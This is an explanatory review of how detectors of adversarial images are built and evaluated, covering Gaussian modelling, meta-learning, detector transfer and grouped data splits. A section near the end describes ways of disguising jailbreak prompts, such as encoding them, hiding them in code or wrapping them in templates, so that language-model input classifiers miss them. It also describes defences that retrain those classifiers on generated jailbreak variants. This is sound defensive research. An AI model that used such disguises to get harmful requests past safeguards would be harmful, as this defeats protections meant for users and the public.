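The Gaussian model gives a rough estimate of how much worse a detector does without training on examples of the attack. With 45 features and an attack that shifts them by Δ = 4, a detector trained on labelled examples of that attack has an AUC of 0.998, while one that measures only the distance from the benign average has an AUC of about 0.85. If the attack shifts the features by the same amount in a different direction, the second detector does equally well, but the first may fall to 0.5. Adding features without increasing the shift lowers the second detector's AUC, which would be about 0.57 with 2,048 features.

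In 2022, Cheng and colleagues compared detectors trained only on benign CIFAR-10 images with small neural networks trained on labelled benign and attacked images. They trained both kinds on each of three feature sets: LID, Mahalanobis scores, and their own 45 principal-component and curvature features.

Supervised training did better with all three feature sets, by the smallest margin with Cheng and colleagues' own features. Cheng and colleagues intended the supervised results as an upper limit, since those detectors were trained on examples of the attacks they were tested on. The comparison therefore measures how much labels help in detecting a known attack, not which kind of training is better for detecting an unknown one.

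The performance of detectors trained only on benign inputs depended heavily on the choice of features. Averaged over eight attacks, the best AUC was 0.721 with LID, 0.859 with Mahalanobis scores and 0.949 with the 45 features. The best detector using the 45 features had an AUC of at least 0.999 for FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method, but 0.943 for Carlini–Wagner, 0.846 for DeepFool and 0.825 for an attack that changes one pixel. On CIFAR-100, its AUC was 0.816 for Carlini–Wagner and 0.733 for DeepFool. Krakover and colleagues' CLIP-based detector was also weak on these two attacks.

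A high score on a sophisticated attack can also be misleading. The detector had an AUC of 0.989 against AutoAttack, which combines several strong methods. Cheng and colleagues suggest that combined attacks leave more traces, but the score may also reflect AutoAttack's L∞ budget of 0.3, nearly ten times the 8/255 they allowed PGD.

Cheng and colleagues then tested attacks that were generated on ResNet-18 and used against the VGG16 classifier they were protecting. Their benign-only detector had an average AUC of 0.914 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.742 for a Mahalanobis detector trained on labelled attacks against VGG16. The two detectors used different features, so this result does not show that benign-only training transfers better. Benign-only detectors with LID and Mahalanobis features did so poorly on this test that Cheng and colleagues compared their detector with the stronger supervised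 versions instead.

A detector that flags anything unusual may also flag harmless images. When Cheng and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 to the benign test images, their detector's AUC for distinguishing these images from adversarial ones fell from 0.949 to 0.867. With four times as much noise, it fell to 0.784. Ma and colleagues included noisy images in their training data to prevent such false alarms.

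### Students that copy a teacher

*Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection* (Rojas, 2025) adapts a method that manufacturers use to find defective products. The "teacher" is a ResNet-18 with the same weights as the protected classifier. Ten smaller "student" networks learn to reproduce the teacher's features on clean images.

On an attacked image, the teacher's features change in ways the students never learned to copy. The detector measures the average squared difference between the students and the teacher, and how much the students differ from one another. It expresses each quantity in standard deviations from its average on clean images, adds the two, and averages the sum over the whole image to get a single score.

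Rojas trained the students on clean images only, but chose which weights to keep by testing on FGSM images. The main tests used PGD, and the comparison included a Mahalanobis detector trained on FGSM. The table gives the area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate, for false-alarm rates up to 20%. A perfect detector scores 0.200, and guessing scores 0.020.

| Dataset | Students, PGD at 8/255 | Mahalanobis, PGD at 8/255 | Students, PGD at 32/255 | Mahalanobis, PGD at 32/255 |
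|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| SVHN | 0.185 | 0.157 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.087 | 0.167 | 0.198 | 0.200 |
| ImageNet | 0.023 | 0.154 | 0.068 | 0.191 |

The students did well on digits and house numbers but poorly on more varied pictures. On ImageNet, the attack with a budget of 8/255 made the classifier mislabel every image, and the students did barely better than guessing. Rojas suggests that varied images make the teacher's behaviour harder to copy, and that larger students might help. The ImageNet result comes from a single training run with little tuning.

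The Mahalanobis detector transferred well from FGSM to PGD, but on CIFAR-10 it unexpectedly got worse at detecting FGSM itself when the attack budget increased. Its score fell from a perfect 0.200 at 32/255 to 0.150 at 64/255, while the students kept a perfect score. The Gaussian model assumes that a larger budget moves the features further in the same direction, which is not always true of real features.

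Rojas also tested ACGAN, a detector trained on real and computer-generated images without any attacks. It checks how real an image looks and whether a second network assigns it the same class as the protected classifier. On CIFAR-10, ACGAN was the best detector against PGD at 4/255, scoring 0.155 against 0.096 for Mahalanobis and 0.046 for the students, so training without attacks does not always make a detector weak against small perturbations. ACGAN's score fell to 0.111 at 64/255. According to Rojas, ACGAN works only while the second network can still recognise what is in the picture.

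### Training on synthetic perturbations

A designer can also train an ordinary two-class detector on artificial perturbations that cover a wider range than any one attack. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery*, do this in four steps:

1. Run FGSM on clean images, subtract each source image from its attacked version, and fit a Gaussian distribution to the 1,000 resulting noise patterns.
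2. For every batch of training images, shift the mean and covariance of that distribution at random, and draw new noise from it.
3. Keep the noise only at sharp edges within the parts of the picture that stand out or that influence a classifier most.
4. Add the noise to half the images in the batch, label them adversarial, and train the detector to separate them from the rest.

The detector never trains on real adversarial images, but it needs a real attack for the noise statistics. On CIFAR-10, statistics from other attacks worked about as well as those from FGSM. Performance fell significantly when Wang and colleagues estimated the statistics from fewer than 500 noise patterns.

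Their mathematical argument for the method is that if the noise from every attack is Gaussian, all the noise distributions lie within some distance of FGSM's, so enough random variations on FGSM's noise will cover them. But by their definition, any two distributions a finite distance apart count as close. The argument does not establish how wide a range the training noise must cover, or whether a detector could still tell that range from harmless camera noise, so the case for the method rests on its test results.

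Wang and colleagues tested it on ImageNet photographs, with a budget of 4/255 for the attacks that have one. The AUC was between 0.986 and 0.994 against eight gradient-based attacks, including PGD. They also tested it against attacks that use generative models, which learn to produce realistic pictures. CDA and TTP use generative adversarial networks, while Diff-Attack and Diff-PGD use diffusion models, which build pictures by gradually removing noise. The table compares the full method with a version that skips the edge selection in step 3, and with EPSAD, an earlier detector that uses a diffusion model.

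| AUC | CDA | TTP | Diff-Attack | Diff-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation Forgery | 0.988 | 0.968 | 0.922 | 0.922 |
| Without edge selection | 0.987 | 0.724 | 0.523 | 0.555 |
| EPSAD | 0.967 | 0.700 | 0.470 | 0.151 |

EPSAD had an AUC above 0.99 on all eight gradient attacks but only 0.151 on Diff-PGD, so good transfer within one family of attacks did not carry over to another. An AUC of 0.151 is much worse than guessing. It means that in about 85% of pairs, the detector scored the attacked image as more normal than the clean one. A likely reason is that Diff-PGD uses a diffusion model to make its images look natural, and EPSAD also uses one to score images. Reversing the scores would give an AUC of 0.849, but a defender who had never seen the attack would not know to do so.

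The edge selection accounts for most of Perturbation Forgery's success against three of the four generative attacks. Wang and colleagues added it because they knew such attacks concentrate their changes in detailed and prominent parts of a picture. The selection made almost no difference for CDA, which spreads its changes more evenly. Although the detector was trained without examples of these attacks, its designers knew what traces to expect, and a defender facing a truly new attack would lack that knowledge.

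## How can a detector learn a new attack or a new classifier from few examples?

A defender who has caught five images from a new attack usually has many thousands from older attacks. The defender can train a detector on the old images and then fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on the five new ones. This can work poorly because the first stage of training does nothing to make the second effective. In meta-learning, the designer repeatedly uses old attacks to simulate the arrival of a new one, and looks for starting weights that let the detector learn a new attack from a few examples.

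### Meta-learning with MetaAdvDet

Chen Ma and colleagues applied meta-learning to detection in MetaAdvDet. They built 20,000 small tasks from their training data, each containing benign images and images from a single attack. Each task has a support set of one or five labelled examples per class, which the detector learns from, and a query set of 35 other images per class, which are used to measure how well it has learned.

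The system uses two networks with the same structure, a master network with weights θ and a task network. Training proceeds in batches of 30 tasks:

1. Copy the master network's weights into the task network.
2. Train the task network on the support set for 12 steps. Each of these inner updates is θ′ ← θ′ − 0.001 · ∇L(θ′; support), where L is the classification loss and θ′ starts at θ.
3. Measure the adapted network's loss on the query set, and compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the starting weights: G = ∇_θ L(θ′; query).
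4. Repeat these steps for the other tasks, starting from the same θ each time.
5. Add up the 30 gradients and change the master network: θ ← θ − 0.0001 · ΣG. This is the outer update.

The outer update reduces the loss that remains after adaptation, which can lead to very different starting weights from ordinary training. Suppose a detector has a single weight w, and its loss is 4(w − 2)² on attack A and (w − 6)² on attack B. Ordinary training minimises the sum of the two losses and settles at w = 2.8, near the best value for A, because A's loss is steeper. But the steeper loss also makes A quicker to learn, so one inner step with a learning rate of 0.1 covers 80% of the distance to the best value for A and only 20% for B. Meta-learning minimises the sum of the losses after this step, and settles at w = 5.2. After one step of adaptation to each attack separately, the two losses add up to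 6.7 when starting from w = 2.8 and 2.0 when starting from w = 5.2.

When a new attack arrives, the defender copies the master network, trains the copy on the support set for 20 steps and uses it as the detector. The network takes pixels as input and has three convolutional layers and about 76,000 weights.

### Nine old attacks and five new ones

Chen Ma and colleagues generated adversarial images with 15 attacks. They trained on nine, including FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner, and used one more to choose settings. The five test attacks were DeepFool, NewtonFool, EAD, an attack that bends the image and a "semantic" attack that turns it into a negative. They tried to keep similar attacks in the same set, but they tested on EAD, which is a variant of Carlini–Wagner with an extra penalty.

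They averaged F1 over 1,000 test tasks, each with 30 query images. For comparison, they trained an ordinary network of the same design on all the older attacks and fine-tuned it on the same support sets.

| F1 on new attacks | Ordinary network, one shot | MetaAdvDet, one shot | Ordinary network, five shots | MetaAdvDet, five shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.495 | 0.685 | 0.639 | 0.791 |
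| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.987 | 0.852 | 0.993 |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 0.782 | 0.848 | 0.885 | 0.944 |

Giving the ordinary network equal numbers of benign and attacked training images changed its scores by at most 0.044 in either direction.

The CIFAR-10 scores are less impressive than they look, because Chen Ma and colleagues treated benign images as the positive class. If a query set has 15 benign and 15 attacked images, a detector that labels all 30 benign gets 15 right and 15 wrong, for an F1 of 30/(30 + 15), or 0.667. MetaAdvDet's one-shot score of 0.685 is barely higher. A detector that guessed at random would score about 0.5, the same as the ordinary network. The five-shot score on CIFAR-10 and all the MNIST scores are well above 0.667.

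NeuralFP, a rival detector trained only on benign images, did slightly better than MetaAdvDet at one shot on CIFAR-10, scoring 0.698. But it used the best threshold for each task, and a threshold that accepts every image would already have scored 0.667. With five shots, NeuralFP scored 0.700.

With one example of a new attack, MetaAdvDet did best on attacks that alter the picture conspicuously. Its one-shot F1 on CIFAR-10 was 0.811 for the attack that bends the image, 0.763 for the negatives and 0.647 for NewtonFool, which makes small changes. Chen Ma and colleagues give no separate scores for EAD and DeepFool, but those two must average about 0.60 if all five attacks count equally in the overall average.

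Only the new attack was limited to a few examples. The nine older attacks supplied about 404,000 adversarial CIFAR-10 images for training, all made against a single classifier. SimCat, the linear detector on a frozen embedding, was trained without examples from older attacks.

Most of MetaAdvDet's advantage seems to come from its starting weights. After one step of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, it scored higher than the ordinary network did after any number of steps that Chen Ma and colleagues tried. One small step hardly changes the weights, so the master network must already have been extracting useful features.

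### Comparing images with class averages

*Enhancing Generalization in Few-Shot Learning for Detecting Unknown Adversarial Examples* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) focuses on those features. When a new attack arrives, its detector, PAD, averages the features of the support images in each class to get a "prototype". It then assigns each new image to the class with the nearer prototype, without changing the network.

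If f(x) is the feature vector of image x, and o₀ and o₁ are the benign and adversarial prototypes, the probability that x is adversarial is

p = exp(−‖f(x) − o₁‖²) / [ exp(−‖f(x) − o₀‖²) + exp(−‖f(x) − o₁‖²) ]

For example, suppose the benign prototype is (1, 1), the adversarial prototype is (3, 1) and a new image has features (2.5, 2). The squared distances are 3.25 and 1.25, which gives a probability of 0.88 that the image is adversarial.

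A detector that compares distances to two averages draws a flat boundary between them, like the detector in the Gaussian model. The features in that model are fixed, but Liu and colleagues train their features on 20,000 tasks built from old attacks, adjusting the network so that each query image lies close to the right prototype. In terms of the model, this training aims to increase the shift Δ relative to the noise in the averages.

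With one or five examples, the averages are still noisy, so PAD also uses the unlabelled images it has to classify. It centres and rescales the features of the support and query sets, each around its own average. It then provisionally divides the query images between the two classes, moves each prototype a fifth of the way towards the average of its labelled and provisionally assigned images, and repeats this 20 times. The division uses optimal transport, which finds the assignment of images to prototypes with the smallest total distance, given that half of the query images must be assigned to the adversarial class.

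Liu and colleagues repeated the test with the same nine training attacks. The table gives the F1 scores of several versions of PAD, in per cent. The ImageNet experiments used ten classes.

| Version of PAD | CIFAR-10, one shot | CIFAR-10, five shots | ImageNet, one shot | ImageNet, five shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small filters and pooling at the start of the network | 66.8 | 61.8 | 65.7 | 82.1 |
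| One layer of large filters, no pooling | 80.8 | 87.4 | 71.6 | 85.3 |
| The same, with centring and rescaling | 84.2 | 88.3 | 76.9 | 87.2 |
| The same, with prototypes updated from the query images | 85.3 | 88.9 | 79.1 | 88.4 |

On CIFAR-10, most of the improvement came from changes to the start of the network. Pooling replaces neighbouring values with their average, which can erase a faint pixel-level perturbation before later layers process it. Features also depend on training. An ordinary classifier with the same improved design scored 50.0% and 51.4% on CIFAR-10 when only its last layer was fine-tuned.

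The last two rows of the table assume that the detector receives a batch of images with equal numbers from each class. In a real system, nearly every image in a batch may be benign. The constraint would then push about half of them towards the adversarial prototype and cause many false alarms. Centring has a similar problem, because the average of a mostly benign batch differs from that of a balanced support set. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of equal classes may hurt performance on unbalanced data. For a detector that examines one image at a time, the second row gives the relevant figures, which are still well above MetaAdvDet's.

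Liu and colleagues also ran MetaAdvDet on their own version of the data. On CIFAR-10 its F1 was seven or eight points below the original results, at 60.5% with one shot and 72.2% with five. Labeling every example benign would give an F1 of 66.7%, higher than the one-shot score, but would be right only 50% of the time, while MetaAdvDet was right 60.3% of the time. F1 can therefore rank a detector that has learned something below one that gives every example the same label.

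PAD was weaker than MetaAdvDet against AutoAttack and another combined L∞ attack on CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues suggest that the other detectors had overfitted to the L∞ attacks in the training data, which would help them detect similar attacks.

### Replacing the protected classifier

MetaAdvDet and PAD take only the image as input, so replacing the protected classifier changes the attacks they must detect but not the features they use. Chen Ma and colleagues trained MetaAdvDet on attacks against one network and tested it on attacks against another. Training included every type of attack. One-shot F1 on CIFAR-10 was between 0.832 and 0.854, well above the 0.685 for new types of attack on a classifier seen in training.

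A detector that uses the classifier's internal activations has more to relearn. In *GraphRectify* (October 2026), Vashagh and Razavi-Far keep most of such a detector and train a new connection between it and the new classifier. The original detector works in four steps:

1. It takes the activations at four stages of the classifier, averages each filter's output over the image, and uses a small trained layer to convert each stage into 128 numbers. Each set of 128 is called a node.
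2. It measures the cosine similarity between every pair of nodes and sets negative values to zero. It then adds 1 to each node's similarity with itself and scales each node's similarities to sum to 1. A node whose similarities to the four nodes are 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.3 (the first being its similarity to itself) gets weights of 0.8, 0.2, 0 and 0.
3. It updates each node from its own values and the weighted average of all the nodes, and does this twice.
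4. It summarises the result in 273 numbers, and a small network turns them into a score. The summary consists of a weighted average of the nodes, the largest value in each position, the 16 similarity weights and a measure of how much similar nodes disagree.

The similarities form a weighted graph that differs from image to image. Vashagh and Razavi-Far expected an attack to disturb the relationships between stages and hoped a detector could recognise the disturbance in another classifier too.

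When the operator replaces the classifier, steps 2 to 4 stay as they are. The designer trains only the layers that convert the new classifier's activations into nodes, along with a correction for each node:

corrected node = v_new + 0.1 · tanh( R(v_new, v_old) )

Here v_new is the node from the new classifier, v_old is the corresponding node from the old classifier for the same image, and R is a small trained network. The tanh function outputs values between −1 and 1, so the correction can change each number by at most 0.1, about a tenth of the number's typical size. This limit stops the correction from overriding the new classifier's features. Every correction requires the old classifier's activations, so the operator has to keep running it alongside the new one.

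### Results with 1% to 100% of the data

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested three classifier replacements, two between ResNets of different depths and one from a ResNet to MobileNetV2, a different type of network. They compared GraphRectify with a detector of the same design trained from scratch on the new classifier. The table gives the AUC for each share of the new training data, averaged over the three replacements and four attacks, all of which were also designed to evade the detector. STL-10 is a set of photographs with relatively few labels.

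| Share of data | CIFAR-10, from scratch | CIFAR-10, GraphRectify | STL-10, from scratch | STL-10, GraphRectify | SVHN, from scratch | SVHN, GraphRectify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.867 | 0.826 | 0.727 | 0.564 | 0.771 | 0.903 |
| 5% | 0.910 | 0.933 | 0.802 | 0.758 | 0.838 | 0.944 |
| 10% | 0.916 | 0.943 | 0.821 | 0.819 | 0.830 | 0.947 |
| 25% | 0.905 | 0.942 | 0.824 | 0.869 | 0.834 | 0.943 |
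| 100% | 0.888 | 0.932 | 0.840 | 0.870 | 0.821 | 0.954 |

Averaged over the datasets, training from scratch scored higher at 1% (0.789 against 0.764), and GraphRectify scored higher from 5% upwards. GraphRectify's average rose to 0.878 at 5%, 0.903 at 10% and 0.918 at both 25% and 100%. Its largest gain over training from scratch was for the switch to MobileNetV2, with an AUC of 0.850 compared with 0.781. Using the old detector on the new classifier without adaptation gave an AUC of 0.299, far worse than guessing.

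Reusing a detector helps least when data are scarcest, which seems odd. Vashagh and Razavi-Far suggest that a detector trained from scratch is simpler, and so easier to fit to a few examples, but the layer sizes do not support this. Both methods train the same conversion layers. GraphRectify also trains about 100,000 weights for its corrections, about as many as the detector trained from scratch has in its graph and scoring layers.

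The number of training updates may explain more. One per cent of the training data is about 90 images on STL-10, 420 on CIFAR-10 and 700 on SVHN. The detectors trained in batches of 128 images, with five passes through the data on STL-10 and CIFAR-10 and 30 on SVHN, so they received only about 5, 20 and 180 updates respectively. GraphRectify did worst on STL-10 and won easily on SVHN. It may need more updates to fit its new nodes to the frozen graph, so longer training on the same few images might help. The experiments cannot separate the effect of more data from the effect of more training.

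A cap on training may also explain the plateau. Vashagh and Razavi-Far used at most 20 batches per pass. On CIFAR-10, a detector that could draw on all the data therefore trained on no more than 12,800 of the 42,000 images, and received the same number of updates as one that could draw on 10%.

The old classifier's activations appear to matter more than the reused detector. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far kept the frozen graph but removed the corrections, the overall AUC was 0.819, lower than the 0.840 for training from scratch. Keeping the corrections but replacing the old classifier's nodes with zeros also gave 0.819. The full method, with access to both classifiers, reached 0.877. Part of the gain may come from running each image through two networks. Training a detector from scratch on the activations of both classifiers would test this, but Vashagh and Razavi-Far did not include that comparison.

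Data may not be scarce in practice either. An operator who trained the new classifier already has benign images and can run PGD on them to make adversarial ones. The 1% results matter more for someone who obtained the classifier from elsewhere and has few images of the kind it classifies.

### Resetting the thresholds for a new dataset

GraphRectify was 70.8% accurate at a threshold of 0.5. Under the Gaussian model, its AUC of 0.877 corresponds to about 79% accuracy at the best threshold, so some of its errors probably come from a poorly chosen threshold. Resetting the threshold using benign images could reduce these errors without retraining.

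In *RobustEdge*, Moitra and colleagues found that 200 benign images were enough to adapt a detector to a new dataset. Their small network gives attacked images a higher "energy" than benign ones at each of its three layers. Each of the first two layers accepts an image as benign if its energy is below the 62nd percentile for benign images, flags it if its energy is above the 97th, and otherwise sends it to the next layer. The third layer flags images above the 92nd percentile. For the new dataset, they kept the network's weights and recomputed these percentiles from the benign images alone.

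That number is plausible, because a threshold at the 92nd percentile should flag 8% of benign images. If the designer estimates the percentile from 200 images, the actual rate will typically be within about two percentage points of 8%.

A detector trained on TinyImageNet reached AUCs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 above 0.9 for gradient-based attacks and above 0.7 for attacks that use the classifier's loss but not its gradients. A detector trained on CIFAR-100 worked on CIFAR-10 but did poorly on TinyImageNet, which has twice as many classes as CIFAR-100 and larger images. Changing the threshold could not fix this, because the detector's scores separated attacked images from benign ones poorly.

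MetaAdvDet also transferred better from Fashion-MNIST to MNIST than in the other direction. Its one-shot F1 was 0.956 on MNIST after training on Fashion-MNIST, but 0.799 on Fashion-MNIST after training on MNIST. An ordinary network trained on Fashion-MNIST also scored 0.950 on MNIST, so the higher score mainly reflects how easy attacks on MNIST are to detect.

### Turning one caught attack into a thousand

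Defenders of language models have tried to generate more examples from the few attacks they catch. These attacks are jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give harmful information it would normally refuse to provide. Jailbreaks need not be small changes to an ordinary input, but the defence is often still an input classifier, which labels each prompt safe or unsafe. Such classifiers can miss unfamiliar attacks. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that LlamaGuard-8B blocked 72% of 100 plainly worded unsafe prompts but far fewer after the researchers encoded them, hid them in computer code or wrapped them in a template.

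In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured how quickly a defender could learn to detect new jailbreaks. They took one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. For each strategy, they asked a language model to summarise how the example worked and then write a similar jailbreak for a different harmful request, making 1,000 attempts in all. They fine-tuned an input classifier, Llama-Guard-2, on the results and ordinary user prompts.

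The success rate of new attacks using the same strategies fell by 99.6%. It fell by 93.6% for variants the classifier had not been trained on, such as requests in Morse code when the observed attack used a simpler cipher. If half the attempts had succeeded before, about 1 in 500 would succeed afterwards, or about 3 in 100 for the variants.

These thousand jailbreaks are not independent, and neither are twenty attacks on one photograph of a truck. But the jailbreaks differ in the harmful request and share a strategy, which the detector should learn, whereas the truck that the image attacks share is irrelevant to detection. The jailbreaks also share the quirks of the original example and of the model that wrote them, which may be one reason the defence was weaker against variants. Peng and colleagues still found that generating more examples from each observed jailbreak greatly improved the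 defence.

They also tested logistic regression on an embedding of the prompt, a design close to SimCat's. It reduced attacks' success rate, but its performance dropped more on the variants than the fine-tuned classifier's did. Another defence, which used a language model to write text-matching rules, was very effective against the observed strategies but also lost much of its advantage on the variants.

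After fine-tuning, the classifier refused only slightly more harmless prompts. Peng and colleagues note that using prompts from the same collection, WildChat, for both training and measuring refusals probably helped keep refusals low. The refusal rate could be higher for harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, such as an innocent message in Morse code.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a classifier in commercial use that can learn new threats from few examples. Its developers start with at least 30 examples of a new attack and a description of it. They apply the same disguise to harmful and harmless requests in roughly equal numbers, so that the classifier cannot succeed by flagging the disguise. If the new threat is a subject, such as help with illegal gambling, they generate harmless prompts on closely related topics.

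Both methods depend on someone noticing the attack. Peng and colleagues assume that the operator can identify harmful answers after the model has sent them, and they used a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge. *Forewarned is Forearmed* (2025) proposes generating jailbreak-like prompts before a new attack appears, to avoid the delay before someone notices it. The researchers acknowledge that attackers may devise prompts that the generated ones don't cover, and that the classifier may overfit to synthetic prompts.

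Generating more examples from one detected attack is harder for images than for text. A language model can often work out a jailbreak's strategy from its text and apply it to another request. An adversarial image doesn't reveal the program that made it, and the defender cannot isolate the perturbation without the source image. Perturbation Forgery generates its own noise, but even it needed source images to measure the noise of a real attack.

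## How should benign and adversarial examples be split between training and evaluation?

A tester should split the source images between training and evaluation first, then put every version of an image in the same set as its source. This is called a grouped split. Shuffling all the examples together before splitting them, as is usual in classification, puts near-copies of the test images in the training set and makes the score hard to interpret.

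### What a random split does

Suppose a designer has 500 benign images and one adversarial version of each, shuffles all 1,000, and uses 800 for training and 200 for testing. For any test image, 800 of the other 999 images are in the training set, so the chance that its counterpart is among them is 800/999, or about 80%. About 160 of the 200 test images therefore have a near-copy in the training set, and the other 40 form about 20 pairs within the test set.

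*Don't Push the Button!* (2024), a paper on data leakage in machine learning, uses the term "similarity leakage" for training and evaluation sets that share some or all of their data. This normally raises scores, because a copy has the same label as the original. *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) measured the effect on object detection in driving images. The researchers started with a clean split and leaked images in steps. Two standard scores rose by more than 12% in each of the first two steps, but never by more than 5% when the split already leaked. With adversarial examples, however, the near-copy often has the opposite label.

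### Which way the score moves

A detector that memorised its training images and gave each new image the label of the most similar one would learn nothing about attacks. On the 160 test images whose benign or adversarial counterpart is in the training set, it would give the counterpart's label, which is always wrong. It would guess on the other 40 and get about half right, so its overall accuracy would be about 10%. With a grouped split, which keeps each image and its counterpart in the same set, its accuracy would be about 50%.

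Suppose the designer attacks 100 photographs in five ways each and uses 500 unrelated photographs as the benign class. After a random 80/20 split, an attacked test image almost always has another attacked version of the same photograph in the training set, with the same label. The chance that all four other versions are in the test set is about 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. A detector that flags anything closely resembling an attacked training image would therefore catch 99.8% of the test attacks with no false alarms, but it would catch no attacks on new photographs.

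If the collection also includes the benign originals of those 100 photographs, a detector that has memorised the photographs tends to flag the originals too, because most of the versions in its training data were adversarial. Leakage then raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate.

Most detectors only partly memorise their training data. The Gaussian model from earlier sections roughly shows the effect on a linear detector, whose weights w are the difference between the average adversarial and average benign example. If the source of an attacked test image is among the n benign training images, w contains −1/n times the source's features. This lowers the test image's score by about ρd/n, where d is the number of features and ρ is the correlation between the source and the attacked image. A training image made by attacking the same source raises the score by a similar amount.

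With Δ = 2, 400 training images per class and a correlation of 0.9 between versions of a photograph, the model gives these accuracies:

| Data | Uncorrelated features | Random split | Grouped split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 photographs and one attacked version of each | 2,048 | 28% | 81% |
| 500 photographs and one attacked version of each | 50 | 83% | 84% |
| 100 photographs attacked five ways, 500 unrelated benign ones | 2,048 | 82% | 64% |
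| 100 photographs attacked five ways, 500 unrelated benign ones | 50 | 84% | 82% |

SimCat's embedding seemed to behave as if it had 50 to 100 uncorrelated features, so a random split might change the score of a detector that uses such an embedding by only a few points. A deep network trained on pixels can memorise individual pictures, so a random split could change its score by much more, in either direction.

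### Splitting by source image

A grouped split takes six steps:

1. Give every source image an identification number. Duplicates and near-duplicates, such as neighbouring frames of a video, share a number.
2. Give every altered version the number of its source, whether the alteration is an attack, random noise, cropping or compression.
3. Shuffle the numbers instead of the images, and assign 80% of them to training and 20% to testing.
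4. Put each image on the side its number belongs to.
5. Use only the training side to compute anything the detector takes from data, such as feature averages, principal components or a reference set of normal images.
6. Check that no number appears on both sides.

An 80/20 split of 500 pairs gives 400 pairs for training and 100 for testing. If there are several attacks, the designer should shuffle once and use the same split for all of them. Shuffling separately for each attack could put the FGSM version of a photograph in the training set and its PGD version in the test set.

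Moayeri and Feizi split SimCat's data by pairs. *Measuring the Contribution of Multiple Model Representations in Detecting Adversarial Instances* (2021) did the same with 9,125 pairs, using 90% for training and repeating the random split 100 times.

The same problem arises with text. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) studies classifiers that judge whether a language model's response is harmful. The researchers put every question to 16 models, so each question appears up to 16 times for a given attack. A question that draws a harmful response from one model may well draw one from another, so a classifier could score well by remembering questions. The researchers therefore divided the questions into five parts with similar shares of harmful responses, kept all responses to a question in the same part, and tested on each part in turn.

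To test FeatureLens on visual jailbreaks, Yang and colleagues paired 500 clean photographs with 500 attacked versions at each of four perturbation limits, then randomly split the whole dataset 80/20 into training and test sets. They do not mention keeping each photograph and its attacked version in the same set. If they split the data for each limit separately, about 160 of the 200 test images at each limit had a counterpart in the training set. If they pooled the data and used the same 500 photographs for every limit, exact copies of clean images could also have ended up in both sets.

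The effect on their results is probably modest. With 51 features and 400 training images per class, the shift ρd/n is at most 0.13, which would reduce a linear detector's performance by about one percentage point. But FeatureLens uses more flexible classifiers, which can memorise more. Yang and colleagues call the detector "pre-trained", so they may not have trained it on these images.

### Benign and adversarial images from different sources

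A grouped split does not help if the two classes differ in something other than the attack, because the difference is present in both the training and evaluation sets. For example, a benign image loaded from a file has whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255, but an attack program usually produces fractions. A detector could score perfectly by looking for fractions, but it would then miss every attack saved as an ordinary image file. The designer should save both classes in the same format, then run the attacked images through the classifier again to check that they still fool it, since rounding can undo a small perturbation.

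*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) shows that a classifier can easily identify which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin combined 18 datasets of prompts to train classifiers that detect attacks on language models. Merging two closely related datasets left 17, of which six contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones. For those eleven, knowing the dataset is enough to know the label. A separate classifier that used the language model's internal activations identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time.

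Using the source images as the benign class avoids most of this problem, as long as both versions go through the same processing.

### Keeping only successful attacks

Designers often discard failed attacks from the adversarial class. If they keep every benign image, some benign images have no adversarial counterpart. Chen Ma and colleagues counted successful attacks on a small network when building their detector, MetaAdvDet. Of the 60,000 MNIST training digits, FGSM fooled the network on 23,646, and SPSA, which estimates gradients from the network's outputs, fooled it on 1,260. They used the full original dataset as the benign class, including the digits on which attacks had failed.

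The attack succeeded on only 1,260 of the 60,000 digits, so those digits are probably unusual. They may be smudged, or look like two digits at once. A detector trained on all 60,000 benign digits and the 1,260 attacked ones could learn to flag untidy handwriting, which would raise its score on a grouped test. Discarding the source image whenever its attack fails fixes this.

Images that the classifier gets wrong before any attack need separate treatment, because an attack on one counts as a success even if it changes nothing. One solution is to attack only images that the classifier labels correctly, as *Measuring the Contribution of Multiple Model Representations in Detecting Adversarial Instances* does. But a test that also leaves misclassified images out of the benign set can understate the false-alarm rate. In an invented example, the classifier is 90% accurate, and the detector flags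 2% of correctly classified benign images and 40% of misclassified ones. The test would give a false-alarm rate of 2%, but the rate in use would be 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40%, or 5.8%.

Some operators would be glad to have misclassified benign images flagged, while others would not. A tester can serve both by including these images in the final test and reporting the false-alarm rate on them separately.

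The same researchers kept all the failed attacks and labelled them adversarial. This keeps the pairs complete, but some labels do not fit the definition. They expected this to have little effect for the basic iterative method and Carlini–Wagner, which rarely failed, but said FGSM needed further study.

### Images the classifier has already seen

A classifier usually fits its training images better than new ones. It is more confident about them, and their internal features may lie closer to the class averages. A detector that uses those features can therefore mistake a new benign image for an abnormal one.

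If the designer sets a threshold that flags 5% of benign images from the classifier's training set, and fresh benign images score half a standard deviation higher, the threshold will flag about 13% of the fresh images. The result is worse if the designer takes the benign examples from the classifier's training set and makes the adversarial ones from fresh images. The detector can then learn to distinguish the classifier's training images from fresh ones, and a grouped split will not reveal the mistake.

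A designer can check whether features differ between benign images that the classifier was trained on and fresh benign images by training a temporary detector to tell them apart. An AUC near 0.5 means the features look much the same for both. Measurements of how this difference affects adversarial-example detectors are hard to find, although designers often reuse the classifier's training images. Metzen and colleagues did so for their CIFAR-10 detector. Lee and colleagues avoided the problem by fitting their Mahalanobis detector on part of the classifier's test set.

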